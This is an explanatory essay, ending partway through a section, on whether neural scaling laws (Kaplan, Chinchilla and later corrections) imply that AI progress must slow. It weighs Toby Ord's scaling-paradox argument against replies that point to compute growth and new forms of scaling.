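# Do neural scaling curves imply that AI progress must slow?

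## What a scaling curve shows and how to read its shape

A neural scaling curve plots how a language model's prediction error falls as developers increase its training data, parameters or computation. The curves flatten, so each further gain requires a multiple of the resources that the last one required. Researchers disagree about whether AI progress must therefore slow.

### The quantities on the axes

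Language models get most of their training by predicting text, in a first stage called pre-training. Software splits the text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average, over all positions, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. It is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A probability of one half for the right token gives a loss of 0.69 nats at that position, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30 nats. Raising e to the power of the average loss gives the perplexity, the effective number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, and each reduction of one nat divides the perplexity by about 2.7.

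Loss cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. Even an excellent reader can't know for certain how a stranger's sentence will end. The loss that no amount of data or model size can remove is called the irreducible loss, written E. Any loss above E is called the excess loss, which scaling can remove. Much of the confusion about scaling curves arises because a speaker means one of these and the listener thinks of the other.

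The horizontal axis of a scaling curve can show any of three inputs: the number of parameters (N), which are the adjustable numbers inside the model; the number of tokens the model reads in training (D); or training compute (C), the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP. For each token, training takes about six FLOP per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. This gives the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

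Tracing the curve with full-sized models would be too expensive, so researchers train many small ones, record the final loss of each, fit a formula to the results and extend it to budgets they have not yet tried.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with models of 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found power laws. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The exponent sets how strongly the output responds, and a constant in front, the prefactor, sets the level. For data, their law is

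L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

and the laws for parameters and compute have the same form with smaller exponents. Each holds when the other inputs are plentiful. The last two columns below follow from the exponents by arithmetic.

| Limiting input | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times more | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
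| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

These laws set no lower limit on loss. Taken literally, the data law gives a loss of exactly 1 nat at 54 trillion tokens, and the loss keeps falling towards zero as data increases. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend must eventually flatten, but they saw no sign of flattening at the top of their range.

Two years later a team at DeepMind put the floor in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

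L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The A term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the B term is the penalty for finite training data. (Their runs covered less than one epoch, a full pass over the data, so the formula has nothing in it about repeated text.) To test their conclusions they trained a model named Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, against 60.0% for Gopher.

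For Chinchilla's own size and training data, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 nats. Of this, 1.69 is the floor, 0.08 comes from limited size and 0.16 from limited data. On this fit, increasing size and data further could remove only about an eighth of the loss.

The formula has two inputs, while a budget is a single number, so the next step is to find the best split between them. Fix C, substitute D = C/(6N), and look for the N that makes the loss smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

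αA/N^α = βB/D^β

which means that at the best split the two penalties, each weighted by its exponent, are equal. Solving for the inputs gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). With these back in the formula, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the law collapses to one variable:

L(C) = E + K/C^κ, where κ = αβ/(α+β)

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out the same steps and notes that the compute needed for a target loss grows as (L − E)^(−1/κ). With the original constants, κ is about 0.154. It is smaller than both α and β because additional compute must be split between parameters and data. To halve the excess loss, a developer must halve both penalties, which takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the data. Compute grows with the product of the two, so it must increase about 91 times.

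A split between model size and data is compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for its compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if α and β are nearly equal, the optimal number of tokens per parameter barely changes with the budget. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had instead advised growing model size as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice.

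### What later work corrected

Both laws are now history in the sense that nobody should take their constants at face value. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of dots in a published figure. The published formula did not fit them. Its authors had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds harmless but inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting software had also stopped before it reached the best answer, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The early stop explains a further oddity, which was confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The refitted law is

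L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla had in practice, where the faulty version implied about 70.

The correction gives mixed evidence about a slowdown. Excess loss falls faster with data than the original fit implied, but the floor is 0.12 nats higher, so less excess loss remains. At 1 trillion tokens, the corrected data term is 0.085 nats, less than half the original 0.179. The compute exponent rises from 0.154 to 0.178, so halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 91 times.

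Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) criticise how the field fits these curves in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They mainly object to fits that leave out the floor, E, as Kaplan's did. Using six models from the public Pythia series, they found that dropping E nearly halves the estimated exponent and makes the error of the fit almost ten times larger. They also found that the two-variable Chinchilla formula describes Chinchilla's own data relatively poorly. Separate curves for each model size fit markedly better, as expected with so many more free constants. Stronger evidence against the formula is that the data exponent in these separate fits varies between about 0.3 and 0.6 across model sizes. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D also beat the formula on held-out points, cutting the average error almost in half.

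That critique changes the estimate of κ, the compute exponent, only modestly. The original estimate was 0.154, the neural network's predictions give 0.16, and the corrected formula gives 0.178. These put κ at roughly 0.15 to 0.18, though all three estimates rest on the same set of training runs.

Kaplan's advice and Chinchilla's differ because of technical choices in the studies. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink over a run and which Kaplan's team had kept the same for all models. Barkeshli and colleagues could reproduce most of the gap by changing only whether they counted the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the model can process. These parameters are a large share of the total in small models.

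The constants also depend on the training text. For Gopher's compute budget, the original formula gives an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to runs on C4, a different web dataset, and got 70 billion.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

The same curve supports statements that sound contradictory, because people use the phrase for different relations.

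Under a power law, each equal proportional cut in excess loss requires the same multiple of data. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, state that halving the excess takes 2^(1/α) times the resource, whatever the starting point. With Chinchilla's original data exponent of α = 0.28, halving the data term takes 11.9 times as many tokens, and halving it again takes another 11.9-fold increase. In this sense returns never get worse, although the number of tokens needed grows exponentially with the number of halvings.

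Each equal absolute cut in loss requires a larger multiple of data than the last, until further cuts become impossible. The original data term, 410.7/D^0.28, is 0.179 nats at 1 trillion tokens, 0.094 at 10 trillion and 0.049 at 100 trillion. Suppose a developer starts with 1 trillion tokens, keeps model size fixed and cuts the loss by 0.05 nats at a time, lowering perplexity by about 5% with each cut. After three cuts, only 0.029 nats of the data term would remain, so no amount of additional data could produce a fourth.

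| Data term before and after (nats) | Times more data | Tokens then needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.179 to 0.129 | 3.2 | 3.2 trillion |
| 0.129 to 0.079 | 5.7 | 18 trillion |
| 0.079 to 0.029 | 35 | about 650 trillion |
| 0.029 to less than zero | impossible | none suffices |

The power law holds throughout the table, but the fourth cut is impossible because only 0.029 nats of loss are left to remove. With the corrected constants, the developer reaches this limit much sooner. A single cut of 0.05 nats requires 11 times more data, and a second is impossible.

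The remaining relation concerns scores, such as the percentage of test questions that a model answers correctly. A score may rise by the same number of points for each tenfold increase in the input, a pattern known as logarithmic returns. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports this pattern for models that handle both images and text. Their accuracy on a concept improved linearly only when the number of training examples of that concept grew exponentially. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research non-profit Forethought, finds the same pattern in OpenAI's launch chart for o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers. Accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line, but the horizontal axis shows compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further point requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

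Such a line cannot continue forever either, since no model can answer more than 100% of the questions. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that when test results look straight between about 20% and 80%, a wider range shows them to be the middle of an S-curve. The curve flattens at the top because scores are capped, so the flattening is not evidence that the models have stopped improving. On a harder test, the steep part would be further to the right.

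How fast the required resources grow depends on how progress is measured, so the labels "exponential" and "polynomial" are less helpful than they seem. *The Scaling Paradox* measures accuracy as one divided by the loss. On that measure, under Kaplan's compute law, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. This is polynomial growth, which computer scientists regard as milder than exponential growth, though the essay rightly adds that a 20th power is hardly mild. If progress is measured instead in equal absolute cuts in loss, the same law implies that each cut multiplies the required compute by a larger factor than the last, which is faster than exponential growth. The right measure cannot be determined from the curve alone, because it depends on how much ability a given drop in loss adds, which is a separate empirical question.

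### How axes change the picture

A power law with a small exponent is easily mistaken for logarithmic returns. Write the loss as a multiple of its value at some starting point D₀. Then

(D/D₀)^(−α) = e^(−α ln(D/D₀)) ≈ 1 − α ln(D/D₀)

as long as α ln(D/D₀) is small, and the right-hand side falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase. How long the resemblance lasts depends on the exponent. With Kaplan's 0.050 for compute, three successive tenfold increases take off 10.9%, 9.7% and 8.6% of the starting loss. On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis and a little noise, that is a straight line. With an exponent of 0.28 the same three steps take off 48%, 25% and 13% of the excess, and nobody would miss the bend.

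Data spanning a few orders of magnitude often cannot settle whether returns are logarithmic or follow a power law, and the difference only appears when the curve is extrapolated. The logarithmic forecast is more optimistic because each further tenfold increase in scale brings the same absolute gain, while under the power law the gain shrinks.

Linear axes exaggerate flattening. When Chinchilla's data term is plotted on them from 1 to 100 trillion tokens, two thirds of the fall happens in the first tenth of the width, and the rest looks like a plateau. A plot from 1 to 100 billion tokens, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, has exactly the same shape. A power law plotted this way looks as if it has just levelled off no matter where the chart ends, so that shape on its own is not evidence that scaling has recently hit a wall.

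Logarithmic axes mislead in the opposite direction. A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and a straight line suggests steady progress. *The Scaling Paradox* criticizes Kaplan's well-known graphs for being cropped and stretched so that each line runs from corner to corner. The horizontal axes span many powers of ten, while the vertical axes span about half of one. In the compute graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. Readers have to get this from the numbers along the axes, because the slope on the page is uninformative.

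Log-log axes reveal the approach to the floor, which linear axes hide. If excess loss follows a power law, the line for total loss must bend on these axes. Its slope at any point equals κ times the fraction of the loss that is still excess. With κ at 0.154, the slope is about 0.05 when a third of the loss is excess, and about 0.02 when an eighth is, as at Chinchilla's scale. This explains much of the difference between Kaplan's 0.050 and the much larger Chinchilla exponent, because Kaplan's number describes total loss over a range well above the floor, while κ describes only the excess. The match is only rough, since the two teams used different text and different tokens. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) likewise treats the straight line as an approximation that holds only far above the floor.

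*The Scaling Paradox* notes that Chinchilla's compute curve bends slightly on log-log axes and concludes that it scales even worse than a power law, which is correct for total loss. Barkeshli and colleagues interpret the same bend as the expected result of an intact underlying power law with a floor above zero. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs and got different projections. A forecaster who extends a straight line from small models will therefore be too optimistic about large ones.

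### Reading past the last measurement

The data behind Chinchilla's formula came from training runs of at most 500 billion tokens. The figure of 0.049 nats at 100 trillion tokens is therefore an extrapolation to 200 times that amount, and the table's 650 trillion tokens are even further outside the data. Zhao and Ren describe the power law as the middle of three regimes. In the first, the loss stays flat because the model has too little data to do better than guess, and in the third, the loss settles at its floor. They also show that uncertainty about the exponent makes the range of forecast losses wider with every further multiple of scale.

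Recent tests support this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted scaling laws to several new sets of 128 runs, on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted laws agreed near the data and extrapolated well across about one order of magnitude. Further out, their predictions depended almost entirely on their estimates of the irreducible loss, which varied wildly from set to set. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the original Chinchilla runs that used less compute and tried to predict the losses of those that used more. The formula describes the full dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

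The floor is thus the number that matters most for how much improvement is left, and the one researchers know least well. It is 1.69 nats in the original Chinchilla fit and 1.82 nats in the corrected one, although both fits used largely the same runs. That 0.13-nat difference is larger than the entire data term at 10 trillion tokens in the original fit.

The estimate of E depends on the text, the tokens and probably the models used to fit the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that would remain for an ideal reader. But Barkeshli and colleagues point out that natural language has no true generating model from which to compute this entropy, so it has to be estimated from fitted curves. When they trained very shallow models that read only 100 tokens at a time, the fitted floor was 2.80 nats. Part of the difference from 1.82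 comes from using different text and tokens. Part presumably comes from the models, since a model that sees only the last 100 tokens cannot use anything earlier, however much data it is trained on.

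## The case that the curves imply a slowdown

People who expect a slowdown usually rely on three premises, though they seldom state all of them:

1. Each further gain requires developers to multiply their inputs, not just add to them.
2. Developers cannot keep multiplying their inputs for ever.
3. Nothing else will fill the gap when the multiplying slows.

Conclusion: AI progress will slow.

Only premise 1 comes from the curves. It follows mathematically from the fitted power law if a "gain" means a given percentage cut in excess loss, but if a "gain" means an improvement in what models can do, the premise also needs a claim about how ability depends on loss. Premise 2 is certain in the very long run, because the world has finite amounts of chips, electricity and text. But the argument is only interesting if those limits start to slow progress soon, and their timing is a forecast, as is all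 of premise 3.

Premise 1 alone does not imply that progress slows over time, because a scaling law relates loss to inputs, not to time. If training compute quadruples every year, the Chinchilla constants imply that excess loss falls by about a fifth every year (though by fewer nats each time), and that progress slows once the quadrupling ends.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, made the best-known version of the case in *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought published in January 2025. The paradox is that scaling has produced remarkable models very quickly, even though the scaling laws that inspired it describe very poor returns on resources.

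Ord measures accuracy as a = 1/L, so Kaplan's law for compute becomes

a ∝ C^0.050, or equivalently C ∝ a^20

Doubling accuracy therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Even a 10% improvement takes 6.7 times the compute. By the same steps, the data required grows as roughly the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as roughly the 13th.

Ord then applies a standard from computer science, where researchers often call a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow polynomially and intractable if they grow exponentially. Kaplan's law is polynomial, but Ord points out in the Forethought essay that computer scientists rarely encounter powers higher than 3 in practice and would rarely call a problem with a 20th power tractable. He considers test scores even worse because the resources needed to improve them grow exponentially, which he associates with brute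 force, where a program tries every possible solution in turn.

The standard fits AI imperfectly. Computer scientists care how quickly a method's computing needs grow because they want methods that work on problems of any size. An AI developer may only need to reach a particular level of ability, and steeply rising computing needs won't prevent that if the developer can afford the compute for that level.

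Ord also argues that better algorithms do not change this conclusion. He cites an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but this lowers the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent. Computer scientists, he reasons, would not be impressed by an exponential-time method whose constant kept falling. This is the weakest part of his comparison. Computer scientists ignore constants because a one-off saving matters little when problem size can grow without limit. If the constant instead fell to a third of its value every year for ten years, it would end up 59,000 times lower, which would help a developer as much as having 59,000 times more chips. Whether algorithms can keep improving at that rate for ten years depends on research, not on the exponent.

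### The verdict depends on the measure

Ord's accuracy is the reciprocal of total loss, and Kaplan's law has no floor. Putting the floor back changes the arithmetic in both directions.

| What must halve | Law | Compute required |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Kaplan, no floor | about 1 million times |
| Total loss, starting from Chinchilla's 1.94 nats | Chinchilla, original constants | no amount suffices |
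| Excess loss | Chinchilla, original constants | about 91 times |
| Excess loss | Chinchilla, corrected constants | about 49 times |

On total loss, Ord's figure is too optimistic. A developer can halve the total only if it starts at more than twice the floor, which means above 3.38 nats on the original Chinchilla fit, and Chinchilla itself was already far below that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Ord said that a second halving would take another millionfold increase, and that a third would probably be "game over". If the second halving starts at 3 nats, where the first one ended on Kaplan's graph, it ends at 1.5, which is already below both estimates of the floor. (The comparison between the two datasets is only rough.)

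His figure is far too pessimistic for excess loss. If accuracy is one divided by the excess, the compute required rises as accuracy to the power 1/κ, which is 6.5 with the original constants and 5.6 with the corrected ones. That is still steep, but much less so than a 20th power. If compute grew fourfold each year, developers would halve the excess in about three years, compared with ten under Kaplan's law.

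Both sides can therefore quote true numbers from the same curve. The original fit predicts a loss of about 1.72 nats for a model trained optimally with a million times Chinchilla's compute. A sceptic can point out that this is just 11% below Chinchilla's loss, while an optimist can point out that the extra compute removed almost nine tenths of the loss that could be removed.

The choice is wider than these two measures, because any quantity that rises as loss falls could serve. Take the score

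S = (K/(L − E))^(1/κ)

Substituting the Chinchilla law gives S = C. Doubling compute therefore always doubles the score, and returns do not diminish. This score is contrived, since it is just compute under another name, but nothing in the curve itself shows that it is a worse measure than 1/L. An argument for either measure has to rely on something outside the curve, such as the work a model can do or what people will pay for it.

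Ord accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that prediction error may be a bad measure and that it isn't clear the error score fundamentally matters. He was struck that leading researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei had bet on scale because of this measure, when its numbers were so unimpressive. He also thinks that ability "as felt by an individual" has scaled quite well. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor, which under Kaplan's law lowers the loss by only 19%, yet users found both plainly better. His enthusiasm is limited because anyone would hope to notice a difference after a 70-fold increase, as they would between a £1 and a £70 bottle of wine.

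Premise 1 holds only in its general form, which is that a substantial gain takes a multiple of the compute on any measure seriously proposed for loss. The size of that multiple determines how soon premise 2 starts to matter. It ranges from about 50 to a million depending on the measure, and the right measure can't be determined from the curves.

### "Exponentially more data"

A second line of evidence for premise 1 concerns what models get right rather than their loss. The phrase "exponentially more data" comes from *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), in which Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues studied models that connect images with text. Companies had advertised such models as capable of "zero-shot" recognition, meaning that they could identify things they had never been specifically trained to identify. Udandarao's team suspected that most of those things had appeared many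 times in the models' training data.

They took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests. Most were nouns, such as kinds of fish or flower, but some were activities, such as brushing teeth. They counted how often each concept occurred in five training datasets, the largest of which held 400 million image-caption pairs. A pair counted only if the caption contained the word and image-tagging software found the thing in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were CLIP models, which match pictures to descriptions, and 24 generated pictures from text.

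Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency in all 16 of the paper's main plots. Models scored higher on concepts with 1,000 examples than on concepts with 100, and higher again by about the same number of points on concepts with 10,000. The plots average over concepts with similar frequencies, which hides much of the variation between individual concepts.

Models might do better on common concepts only because the training data is more likely to contain near-copies of the test pictures for those concepts. To check this, the researchers took a dataset of 200 million pairs, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and looked at models trained on the rest. Scores fell substantially, but the straight line remained. They also worried that web datasets all contain much the same mix of concepts, so they repeated the analysis on 30 million artificially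 generated pairs with a deliberately different mix, and again found a straight line.

Their last test covered rare concepts. More than two thirds of the concepts appeared at almost negligible rates in the training data. The team picked 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and collected 130,000 pictures of them for a test named "Let It Wag!". All 40 CLIP models they tested did much worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with gaps of up to 20 percentage points. However, the gap narrowed among the most capable models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. This makes the paper harder to use as proof of a hard limit, because larger models were catching up where data was scarcest.

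This careful study shows that these models learn rare things badly, but it supports premise 1 less directly than its most quoted phrase suggests. It compares different concepts within a dataset, while premise 1 is about growing the whole dataset. Applying the result to premise 1 means assuming that if a concept's count rises from 1,000 to 10,000, models will recognise it as well as they recognise today's concepts with 10,000 examples. That might be too optimistic if common concepts are also easier to recognise, or too pessimistic if models learn general visual skills from a larger dataset that help with every concept.

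The study by Udandarao and colleagues was also about images. They cite earlier studies that linked language models' training data to their performance on factual questions and numerical reasoning, so the effect is probably not limited to images. But those results do not establish a general law for language models.

How much more data a developer needs depends on how many concepts they want the model to improve on. If a dataset has 200 pictures of some bird, a tenfold increase means finding 1,800 more, which is manageable. Doing the same for every rare concept on the web by collecting ten times as much of everything is much harder. The paper suggests rebalancing the data towards rare concepts, which can avoid part of the exponential growth in data.

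Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, cited the paper in 2024 as evidence that scaling will not lead to general intelligence, but its results do not support a conclusion that strong. They do count against the idea that models of this kind generalise freely to things they have hardly seen, an idea Marcus has long disputed. But they do not set an upper limit on what larger models can learn, and they leave open whether a different way of training would need less data.

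### A wall on a benchmark

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, tried to find the limit of scaling on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions. He treated a score of 90% as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence. He drew an S-shaped curve anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵, using an exponent from Hoffmann's scaling law. The curve levels off near 95%. He concludes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points, and that scale alone will no longer lead to general intelligence.

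The paper's more detailed figures do not all agree with this summary. The gain is about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3 at 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. The headline figure therefore applies to compute budgets well above those of his two anchor models. The paper's curve also reaches 95% at 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and keeps rising, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling near 95%.

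A larger problem is that Shukla assumed the flattening. A curve that has reached 90% can rise by at most ten points, however good the next models are. He tried several other families of curve and took their agreement as a sign that the result was robust. But the ones he names (Gompertz, Richards and Morgan-Mercer-Flodin) are also S-shaped growth curves with a ceiling, so they were bound to agree that progress levels off.

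He also appears to have used the wrong exponent. He describes 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann's formula that is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.15. With that value and everything else unchanged, the same rise would spread over roughly twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Each increase would add less at first, and the levelling-off would come much later.

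Even if we accept Shukla's curve, it can be read optimistically. He presents the move from 90% to 95%, which takes 5.6 times the compute, as little improvement for the compute used. But it also halves the number of wrong answers, and 5.6 times is far less than Ord's millionfold increase. The case for a wall would be stronger if it used tests on which models still fail most of the questions, because the 100% ceiling could not explain a slowdown there.

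### From the curves to a forecast

This evidence doesn't show when companies must stop multiplying inputs. Ord argues that they embraced such expensive laws because they had a great deal of room to scale up. An academic would have looked for another approach after seeing that good performance required a larger experiment than any computer science department had ever run, but Sutskever and Amodei saw that a company could pay for it. In the Forethought essay, Ord calls the laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling", and the predictability may matter more to an investor with enough money than the poor scaling does.

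Ord also concedes that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures. If AI could eventually replace more than half of human labour, or bring forward discoveries that would otherwise take centuries, even enormous costs could be worth paying. Financial returns might rise faster than spending, which would encourage a few companies to invest as much as they can. If each generation of models earned enough to pay for training the next, scaling could continue until something other than money ran short, such as electricity, chip factories or data. Ord adds that models might by then be good enough to improve their own algorithms, in which case premise 3 would fail.

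He suggested to 80,000 Hours that if each tenfold increase in training compute raises revenue only fivefold, the companies may eventually be unable to fund further growth.

OpenAI has published a pair of graphs that seem to pass this test easily, with its compute and its revenue both tripling each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), where readers questioned Ord about his essays in February 2026, he doubted that more compute was causing the revenue. If it were, the exponent linking them would have to be almost exactly 1, compared with 0.05 for compute and loss, and it would have to stay there while the company changed both its training methods and its customer base. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. That is a fair objection to treating the graphs as a scaling law, but the concession still holds,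 because a company can pay for its next training run out of growing revenue whatever made the revenue grow. Paying for training this way would become difficult if the growth had depended on finding new customers and they ran out.

Ord's overall position, set out in the same thread, is milder than the three premises. He thinks "compute scaling", the strategy of adding more chips to get more useful abilities, is losing its effectiveness for pre-training. He expects the same to happen soon for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and for letting models think longer when they are used. He is neutral about whether the pre-training laws will continue to hold. These views are compatible because a law can hold perfectly while the next improvement it predicts becomes too expensive.

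Ord does not assert premise 3. In the Tremlett and Ord thread, he told readers that a new form of scaling might always arrive when an old one fades. Progress would then be a stack of S-curves, as he says Moore's law, the long trend in computer chips, might be. But nobody knows whether the next curve will arrive on time, so he argues that the limits of the present ones should make people expect less help from scaling. He put the reduction at about half, so that scaling would still matter but would no longer be the main thing setting the pace. A reader, Ben West, asked whether this meant a half, then a quarter, and so on with each generation. Ord agreed that the slowdown would not be a constant factor but said it was fairly hard to describe in detail. He meant "half" as a rough judgement of how big a deal scaling would be.

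Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, though not necessarily much, because developers still had room to expand reinforcement learning and a lot of new computing capacity was about to arrive. He expected appreciable slowing from 2027. Fast progress during 2026 is therefore no evidence against his forecast, and 2027 will be its first real test. The results may be hard to interpret, since Ord warned that scores on benchmarks that ignore cost could keep rising just because developers spend more on each attempt.

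Ord expects scaling to contribute less, but he is not confident that powerful AI is far away. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away and about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. By transformative AI he means roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

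*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most direct reply to Ord by attacking premise 3. The writer agrees that developers have used up most of the affordable growth in training, but argues that the same case could have been made in 2023, when progress from pre-training was already slowing, and that developers have since found two new things to scale. The writer adds that effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) would keep growing even if spending on AI levelled off as a share of the economy. Better algorithms multiply it by about 3 each year, and better hardware by about 1.4. Together they increase it tenfold every 1.6 years, which the writer expects to bring "continued immense growth in capabilities".

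The first point is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure of premise 3, though two successes do not guarantee a third. The second is meant to reassure, but it still implies a substantial slowdown. Ord's essay estimated that effective compute has recently grown about 12-fold a year, or tenfold every 11 months. If ability rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase, lengthening that interval to 1.6 years cuts the pace of progress to about 58% of what it was, which is close to Ord's estimate that the tail-wind will halve. The 1.6-year figure also depends on algorithms continuing to improve threefold a year while the budgets for testing them grow more slowly.

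## The case that growing inputs offset diminishing returns

People who reject the forecast of a slowdown mostly accept that returns diminish, but they dispute that progress must therefore slow. A scaling curve has no time axis, so the pace of progress also depends on how fast developers add resources. If they multiply their inputs by a steady factor each year, improvement can stay steady even though each step takes more resources than the last.

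### What would count as bad news

In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner argued on Econlib that language models face severe diminishing returns to data. He wrote that someone who had absorbed ten well-chosen economics books would probably not know even twice as much after absorbing a hundred more. He had just read a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's new model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes.

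Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who has long followed scaling research, replied in the comments that Sumner was right and that this should not be news to anyone in AI: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Researchers had measured the power laws in detail and used them to design the models. Gwern compared this to computing in general, where animating an icon in a browser tab now takes more computation than the Moon landings did. A unit of computation achieves far less than it used to, but computers matter far more because the number of units available kept growing under Moore's law.

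Gwern also suspected that Sumner and his acquaintances in AI had talked past each other. An outsider may take "more data" to mean 10% or 50% more, while people who work with scaling laws mean ten times more. With the original Chinchilla constants, 50% more data cuts the data term by 11%, and ten times more cuts it by 48%.

On this view, a claim of diminishing returns needs a baseline. Gwern's short blog entry *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* uses the phrase more strictly, to mean "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws". The rumours about Orion mattered because they hinted at such a shortfall, but they were too vague to establish it. If the model had predicted text less well than the power law forecast, the law would have failed. If OpenAI had used only ten times GPT-4's compute, the law predicted a modest gain, since a tenfold increase removes 30% of the excess loss, while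 the 70-fold steps between earlier GPT models removed 48%. If the model predicted text as well as expected but its test scores did not improve, loss would have stopped being a guide to ability, which is a different problem from a flattening curve. Gwern also allowed for more mundane explanations, such as a failed training run.

This is a fair test of the scaling law because the results could contradict it. However, it does not address Ord's point that the next gain can become too expensive even if the law holds.

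### From growth in compute to a pace of progress

Suppose compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g every year, so that C(t) = C₀gᵗ. Putting this into the law L(C) = E + K/C^κ gives, for the excess loss X = L − E,

X(t) = X(0) · g^(−κt)

Each year multiplies the excess by the same number, g^(−κ). The exponent and the growth factor affect the path only through the product κ ln g, so a shallow curve with fast-growing inputs gives the same progress over time as a steeper curve with slower-growing ones. For any history of compute, steady or not, the rule at each moment is

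proportional rate of fall in X = κ × proportional rate of growth in C

and the percentage pace drops only when the growth rate of compute drops.

Suppose a score has logarithmic returns to compute, S = a + b log₁₀C, and compute C grows by a factor of g each year. Then S(t) = S(0) + (b log₁₀g)t, so the score rises by the same amount every year. If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, fourfold yearly growth adds about six points a year.

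This works only if compute grows multiplicatively. If a developer instead adds an amount equal to its starting compute each year, so that C(t) = C₀(1 + t), compute doubles in the first year but rises by only 10% in the tenth. The logarithmic score gains 3 points in the first year and 0.4 in the tenth. The table shows the effect on excess loss with κ = 0.154, using the growth rates that Ord took from Epoch AI.

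| Growth in compute | Cut in excess loss, year 1 | Cut in excess loss, year 10 | Excess left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year (better algorithms alone) | 16% | 16% | 18% |
| Fourfold a year (physical compute alone) | 19% | 19% | 12% |
| Twelvefold a year (both) | 32% | 32% | 2% |
| Starting amount added each year | 10% | 1.5% | 69% |

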